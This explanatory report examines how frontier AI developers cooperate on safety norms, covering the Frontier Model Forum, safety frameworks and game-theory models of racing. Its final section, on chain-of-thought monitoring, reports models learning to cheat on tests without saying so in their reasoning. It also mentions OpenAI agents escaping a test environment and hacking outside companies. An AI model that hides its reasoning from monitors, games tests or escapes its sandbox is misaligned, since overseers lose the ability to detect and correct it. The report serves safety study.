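# Cooperation between frontier AI developers as a route to safety norms

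## What cooperation between AI developers means

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete hard for customers, investors and researchers. They also sign joint statements on safety and share warnings about misuse, and they have tested each other's models. Since September 2026, their leaders have talked publicly about slowing down together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has compared this cooperation to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety standards for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

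A frontier developer, or "lab", is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The investor Nathan Benaich judges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead at the end of 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of his yearly survey of the field. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, usually counts as the fourth large lab. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also train large models. Much of these companies' safety work concerns misuse, above all help with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. Groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents in their cyber operations, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Other safety work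 concerns losing control of AI systems, and in particular recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without people.

### Four terms

A safety norm is a safety practice that developers follow and expect one another to follow, whether or not it is written down. If every lab happens to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, but none would comment if a rival stopped, the testing is a shared habit rather than a norm.

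A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges the company to make. Many such promises are a sentence or two long. A safety framework is a more detailed published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. For instance, a company might promise to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until the company has filters that block such requests and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model.

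Verification is any means by which others can tell whether a company is keeping its promise. It can range from publishing a set of figures to having an outsider work inside the company. Anthropic commits to the more intensive kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators from several organisations would check safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

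Verification between competing AI developers is awkward because the details most likely to convince a competitor may also be the ones it could use. An outside review of Anthropic showed this in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had received extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. A rival who reads the published version therefore learns METR's conclusions but has to take many of the reasons for them on trust.

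### Where cooperation begins and ends

Developers cooperate on safety when one company adjusts its practices in response to what its rivals do or promise, or when several companies act through a shared arrangement. Several things that look like cooperation work differently.

A company can adopt a policy for itself without involving other developers. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to the digest of Ars Technica's reporting in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A step like this could lead to cooperation, depending on how a rival responds. At the end of the month, OpenAI responded by joining the call for a slower pace, but it did not commit to concrete measures.

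Companies may also do the same thing at the same time without having agreed to, which lawyers call parallel conduct. For example, two labs might each postpone a release because both saw the same alarming test result. Competition law treats parallel conduct very differently from an agreement, but outsiders can find it very hard to tell which has occurred. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) recounts how the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. The same-day endorsements are equally consistent with a private agreement and with four chief executives reading each other's posts.

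Rivals also do ordinary business with one another. Anthropic has disclosed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, even though Musk had publicly criticised its Claude chatbot, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Such a trade of money for computing power creates no safety norm, but it suggests that personal hostility between the heads of labs need not prevent a deal that benefits both sides.

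Law differs from all of these because it binds companies without their consent, including those that would never have joined a voluntary arrangement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and that in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has released an updated FRONTIER Act with a federal minimum standard. If such bills pass, the companies they cover will have to comply whether or not their rivals do.

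### The forms of cooperation, from loosest to tightest

Six forms of cooperation come up repeatedly. They are listed here roughly from least to most binding, based on what a company gives up and how hard it would be to back out.

1. Copying: one developer adopts a rival's safety practice without any arrangement between them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, complete with offices, badges and laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

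2. Joint statement: several developers put their names to the same public promise. Six US companies did so on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes.

3. Conditional promise: a developer says what it will do if a rival does something. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, contained a promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first.

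4. Information exchange: developers tell one another about dangers they have found, under rules settled in advance. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, have joined its agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, as Meserole told the subcommittee.

5. Mutual testing: one developer tests a rival's model for safety, with the rival's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August.

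6. Agreement to slow down: developers accept a shared limit on the pace of development. This form has the thinnest record. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs each adopt "common limits" on measured capability and cross none of them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea on 4 December, published his company's own data and set out drawbacks of the proposed measure (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

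The order is only approximate. A company could give up far more by making a precise conditional promise than by joining an information-sharing scheme in which it volunteers very little. The forms also overlap. Pachocki's proposal has each lab adopt its limits individually, so on paper it is a set of separate company policies, but it would be cooperation because the labs would adopt the same numbers.

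A more binding form of cooperation does not necessarily achieve more. Developers who copy one another's practices take on no obligation, but within days of Amodei's essay two of the three leading labs had said they would let outside evaluators in. These were only announcements, and evaluators actually working inside the labs would be better evidence. A formal agreement may bind its signatories tightly and still achieve little if its terms are weak or an important developer does not join.

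### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing body for cooperation among the leading US developers is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it jointly on 26 July 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) gives four objectives for the new body, one of which was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. That aim has since dropped out of the core list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now sets out three mandates:

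- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for the safety and security of frontier AI;
- to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
- to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about it.

The Forum focuses on large-scale threats to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. According to Meserole, its executive director, by June 2026 the Forum had set up its information-sharing channel and allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security.

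Member companies pay for the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for business leagues and trade associations. This arrangement raised doubts from the start. Confino (2023) quoted one interviewee who thought it was up to policymakers to make sure that the industry's input did not lead to lax rules. The Forum's policy against lobbying partly addresses this concern, though informing policymakers can be hard to distinguish from advocating. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific policy measures, but in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones.

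According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and have a review process that may delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support outside evaluations and fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company applying in December 2026 would have to beat the models that were widely available in December 2025, but could trail the current leaders by most of a year. The Forum deliberately chose a broad definition to admit more companies that could contribute.

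Even so, few companies have joined the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Updates*, and in June 2026 the members were still the same six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is the most conspicuous American non-member because it is one of the four labs that called for a slower pace in September. DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers are not members either. A best practice that the Forum's members agree on therefore does not directly apply to some of the companies they most fear losing ground to.

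Other groupings overlap with it only partly. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent caused a security breach, more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. Uko (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that all three make "closed", or proprietary, models.

The same three companies are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that writes rules for US brokers and can punish those who break them. The labs had first wanted federal oversight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that work on a standards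 body was under way. According to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), the body might set checkpoints that developers would have to meet as their models grew more powerful. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan who said the founders hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Policing members would be a new function, since none of the Forum's three mandates includes it.

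The existence of such bodies is weak evidence that they change what companies do. The Forum admits companies that already publish risk guidelines and review their models, so a member with good practices may well have had them before it joined. Similarly, when one company appears to copy another, it might have acted the same way regardless. OpenAI, for example, might have given evaluators access without Anthropic's example. Each form of cooperation should therefore be judged by whether, and under what conditions, it leads companies to do anything they would not have done anyway.

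## Why rival developers cut corners, and when they would not

The usual worry about competition between AI developers is that it pushes them to do less safety work than they themselves would like. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the reasoning while all three worked at OpenAI. In outline:

1. Safety work costs time and money.
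2. The first company to reach a new capability gains more than those that follow.
3. Some of the harm from accidents and misuse falls on people other than the company and its customers.
4. Each company therefore does less safety work than would be best for society, and less than the companies would choose if they could all choose together.

The fourth step describes a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but most other motives would make companies more careful, so the assumption gives a kind of worst case.

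### How well the premises hold

Safety work does not always slow a company down, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also easier to sell. The argument that rivals will cut corners requires only that the last dollar spent on safety does less for speed than the same dollar spent elsewhere. That is most plausible for work that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

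The advantage of being first is less certain. A leader can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips and researchers. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want, and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better, and they limit their analysis to cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled when firms deploy AI and found that a first-mover advantage led to premature releases, but that firms could also hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

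The third premise is easy to accept for ordinary accidents. A faulty car can injure pedestrians as well as its driver, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. But a true catastrophe would also destroy the company that caused it, which gives companies some reason to be careful, though not enough. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each of three equal labs would count only about a third of the industry's losses when deciding how fast to go. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more bleakly, that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision, so both race however large it is. That seems to hold only if the danger is much the same whoever gets there first. If one company's caution lowers the overall risk, its own survival gives it a reason to be cautious.

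Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being early, yet they have not abandoned testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and learning from failures comes too late when the harm is irreversible. The developer may also misjudge its own system.

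*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market in which an unsafe developer is sometimes found out, loses its customers and earns nothing. The strength of this deterrent depends on the chance of exposure. For example, if cutting corners raises a company's income by a quarter, a one-in-five chance of losing all its income cancels the gain. Customers can therefore discipline a chatbot maker whose product gives visibly bad advice, but they can do much less about a danger that has not yet occurred.

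Rivalry widens the remaining gap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, when the same resources were split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, they raced even though each expected reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

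### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe this trap with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. The numbers below show how much each company values the result, with A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 5 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners too. So A cuts corners whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same for the same reason. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by being careful. A mutual promise to be careful does not help by itself, because each developer does better by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

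*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI developers are plausibly in this position, because a company that accelerates gains a decisive lead if its competitors hold back and avoids being left behind if they do not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. The table leaves this effect out because in it the companies choose only once, at the same time. Real companies release one model after another and can respond to what their competitors do.

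Repetition can make care worthwhile. Suppose each company stays careful until the other cuts corners, and from then on cuts corners itself. What matters is the discount factor, written δ, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Staying careful is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Care is at least as good when

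3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So each company must value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

This assumes that B notices at once. If B does not notice the cheating for two rounds, A collects 5 twice before B reacts. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + δ², so δ² must be at least 0.5 and δ at least about 0.71. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84. Verification can therefore make an agreement workable by shortening the delay, even if it never catches cheating immediately.

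The discount factor also depends on how likely a next round is. If firms value next round's payoff at 90% of today's, but each round carries a 25% chance that one firm wins outright and leaves nothing to cooperate over, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. That is high enough to sustain cooperation when cheating is visible immediately, but too low when cheating stays hidden for two rounds. If cutting corners also raises the chance of winning, the temptation is larger than 5 and cooperation is harder still. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game played only once. Recursive self-improvement might have this effect, so cooperation could become hardest to sustain when it matters most.

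In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result about delay in a richer model. Two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and advancing it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough and each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, they never race forever. When they find out too slowly, there is one possible equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone) where both race until disaster strikes, though there are still others where they stop.

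When the repeated game is applied to AI safety, the punishment for cutting corners is that the other company cuts corners too, which may endanger everyone. A company might reasonably hesitate to carry out that threat, and its rival might count on this. A narrower penalty that leaves safety work intact would be more believable.

### When trust is enough

A small change to the payoffs produces a different problem, the stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each could catch a hare alone. Here both companies do best when both are careful:

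| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company that cuts corners while its rival is careful now gets 3, instead of the 4 it would get by being careful too, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it values the lead. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p to A and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore better when p exceeds 2/3. A company that trusts its rival enough has no reason to cheat, so cooperation doesn't depend on punishment. But two companies that distrust each other will both cut corners, even though each would prefer that both were careful. In the prisoner's dilemma above, being careful is worth 3p and cutting corners is worth 1 + 4p, so A does better by cutting corners however much it trusts B.

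Askell and colleagues observe that repeated play can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. With a discount factor of δ = 0.6 in the earlier game, two companies that start careful and retaliate if betrayed each get a discounted average of 3 per round. A company that always cuts corners against such a rival gets only 2.6. Each company now prefers to start careful if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

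Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust, or confidence that others will cooperate;
- shared upside, a large benefit when everyone is careful;
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that is careful alone;
- low advantage, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival;
- shared downside, a bad result for everyone when nobody is careful.

In the stag hunt above, improving any one of the last four factors by a single point lowers the trust required from two-thirds to one-half. Liability law, for example, reduces the advantage of a lone corner-cutter. A close contest between front-runners increases that advantage, because a small cut in safety could change who leads. The paper's proposals include correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, joint research on safety problems, and opening development to more oversight. The payoffs in the paper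 are admittedly simplified, since companies can be more or less careful, and can break an agreement by accident or in ways that are open to dispute.

More openness does not always build cooperation. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in ruin. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to ruin, and with high trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. At moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

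### Can knowing more about rivals be dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) raised a different concern about information. They modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

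A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The risk depends on what the teams know. These figures come from the model's formulas for two teams:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk when e = 1, µ = 2 | Disaster risk when e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
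|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead. Every team then picks the same safety level, weighing a slightly better chance of winning against the danger of winning with an unsafe system. When the teams' positions are public knowledge, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead is dangerous. The right-hand column shows that public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the top-left figure rises from 0% to 60%.

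These results rest on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, the top score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the second assumption by letting luck affect who wins in a model of competing states. States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, while those that learn they are close together cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is less dangerous when the states' positions are public than when they are private, except when a small lead makes victory very likely.

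Information about rivals' capabilities has a further benefit when firms can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain. Labs therefore have reason to reveal whether they are keeping a promise while revealing little about how far ahead they are. This is difficult when the promise concerns capability, as with Jakub Pachocki's proposed common limits, because each lab would have to show at least that it was below the limit.

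### Commitments among many players

The Anh Han and his co-authors have modelled the problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try others at random. In their baseline race, safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe developers may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) identifies three zones, which depend on the chance of a setback. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, safe development prevails without intervention when that chance is above about 78%. Below about 33%, taking the risk is better for the players as a group. Between those thresholds, safety would be better for the group, but unsafe strategies tend to spread.

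Han and colleagues then let pairs of players promise to be safe. The promise took effect only if both agreed, and a player who broke it could be punished by being slowed down. Players who refused to promise faced no penalty. In much of the middle zone, the most successful players promised, kept their word and punished those who did not. At low risk, players who openly refused to promise did best. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some players who promised safety and broke their word survived. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar benefits.

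This supports voluntary commitments that carry penalties, but gives little reassurance about promises without them. The White House Accord, as Gan notes, sets no penalties. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders, which matters most in catastrophic cases. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the baseline race, specifies that only the unsafe player bears the risk. If bystanders' losses counted too, haste would be best for everyone in fewer cases. The model's population of 100 players who learn by imitation is also a poor match for four leading labs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most such models assume winner-takes-all races and ignore users' influence.

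*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but built up a private risk of losing, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the researchers' predictions, that a higher cap would make people act more safely and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

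In further analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though that result was weaker and depended on the statistical model. These analyses were unplanned and covered individuals playing for small stakes compared with a lab's, so they provide little evidence of how often companies would cheat. They do suggest that when one developer visibly cuts corners, others may follow.

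### Which game are the labs playing?

The labs' leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt, where each player will cooperate if the others do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Yet more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

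Such statements cannot settle the question, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone be careful than everyone rush, and it would gain by persuading rivals that it would reciprocate. A better test would be whether a lab slows down once it has good evidence that the others have, but nobody has run that test yet. After an open letter in 2023 asked all labs to pause for six months, none did. Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow, which would keep companies racing in either game.

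Labs have sometimes slowed down unilaterally. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked two outside companies in July 2026, Axios reported, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November. Neither step fits a game in which a lab that is cautious alone always loses. But a brief pause after a frightening incident sets a lab back far less than a lasting slowdown would, so these cases show only that some caution is worthwhile for a lab acting alone.

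Developers' incentives to cut corners probably differ between the pace of development and particular safety practices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On pace, much depends on how dangerous the companies think the technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, both racing and restraint are stable in a middle range, and racing is no longer stable when the hazard is high. A lab whose leaders fear disaster could therefore be in a stag hunt, where it would hold back if its rivals did, while a rival that doubts the danger, in the United States or China, still gains by racing.

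Gan assumes that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. In his calculations, a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partway, and most of the benefit would depend on binding them too. The inputs are illustrative guesses, so the comparison between restraining one lab and restraining all of them is more informative than the percentages.

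Safety practices are a more promising place to start. Giving an outside evaluator on-site access probably reduces a lab's lead only slightly, and rivals can soon find out whether the lab has done it.

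## Practices that labs copy from one another

A safety practice that takes little money or effort to adopt, and that outsiders can see, may become a norm among labs without any agreement. After one lab publishes it, employees at rival labs ask why their own company does less, business customers raise it in contract negotiations, and critics compare the labs. A rival can ease this pressure by adopting something similar.

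Labs can also end up with similar practices because they coordinated, or because they all faced the same outside pressure, such as a request from a government. The cause affects how long a practice is likely to last. A lab that only wanted to satisfy a regulator may stop when the regulator loses interest, whereas a lab that fears looking worse than its rivals has reason to continue for as long as they do. Outsiders can look for different traces of each:

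| | Imitation | Coordination | Common pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rivals follow one by one after the first lab publishes | Companies move together | Companies move around a deadline or an incident |
| Content | Later versions borrow the structure and quirks of the first | Companies share wording that none had published before | Versions match the outside request and differ elsewhere |
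| Who adopts | Companies that compete with the first lab for staff and customers | Members of the arrangement | Everyone under the pressure, including companies that ignore the first lab |

Internal records of why a company acted would be better evidence than any of these patterns, but companies seldom publish them. A practice can also have more than one cause, as safety frameworks did.

### Safety frameworks

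Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these were still the only detailed frameworks later that month, when sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks.

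The two later labs kept Anthropic's basic structure, in which capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards. All three frameworks also set conditions for halting work if the safeguards fall short.

The thresholds differ, so the same model could cross one company's and not another's. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's covers only biological and chemical threats, and the model's help is measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is based on how much expected harm the model would add, compared with a world without generative AI.

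By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. The latest edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), looks for nine elements in them:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
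| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted all nine practices. Of the nine companies that came later, only five say when they would halt development, and four commit to testing that draws out a model's full capabilities. Without such testing, a company may wrongly conclude that a model is below a capability threshold.

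Companies also cover different dangers. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, so its document is similar in kind to Anthropic's but less similar in purpose.

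The sequence of the first three frameworks fits imitation well, but METR introduced the concept in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken the idea from METR rather than from Anthropic. For the later nine, the Seoul pledge probably mattered more than rivalry, since all nine companies had signed it. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

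Governments have since turned the practice into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Having a framework is therefore no longer much evidence of voluntary norms there, and the parts that go beyond the legal minimum are better evidence. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that five had published fuller frameworks as US and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

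### Leaving the model's reasoning alone

A second norm concerns how labs train their models. Most frontier models write out their working in English before they answer, in what *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) describes as a scratchpad. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. A lab can have staff or another AI system read it for signs of misbehaviour, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. However, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that the text can leave out what drove an answer.

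Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. If a model writes that it will cheat on a coding test and then does so, the developer could penalise the cheating, the sentence about cheating, or both. Penalising the sentence may teach the model to stop cheating, or to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI's researchers found that models could learn the second. The norm is therefore to judge what the model does and put no direct pressure on what it writes in its reasoning.

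In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued for preserving the ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), called this a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI cited the paper the following month when it released two open-weight models. It wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that, "in accord with these concerns", it had put no direct optimization pressure on either model's reasoning.

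Few norms between labs can be traced this clearly from a shared statement to a company's stated practice. But OpenAI cited its own earlier research in the same passage, and it might have made the same choice without the paper. This also isn't purely a case of one lab copying another, because researchers from rival labs wrote the paper together.

All three leading labs now appear to follow the norm, although the evidence varies in quality:

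- OpenAI treats the ability to monitor its models as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments it makes that a system is safe enough. In April 2026 it also released many of its tests for others to use, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.
- For Anthropic, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites the company's 2025 work as evidence that frontier training avoids direct pressure on the style or content of reasoning.
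- Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Google also described what happened when it broke the rule by accident. In a small training run that fed into no released product, it applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts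 about as often as before.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. Every lab therefore has a selfish reason to keep the norm, since breaking it may mislead the lab about its own model. But a lab under pressure to show good results could also improve them by breaking the norm. The result comes from one small run, though the comparison run is convincing evidence that the penalty caused it.

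The accident also showed how hard it is to check whether labs follow the norm. Outsiders know about this breach because Google disclosed it. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew at the time because the relevant test did not yet exist. That ability gives outsiders a reason to ask whether Google had penalised the model's reasoning, though it does not prove that Google did.

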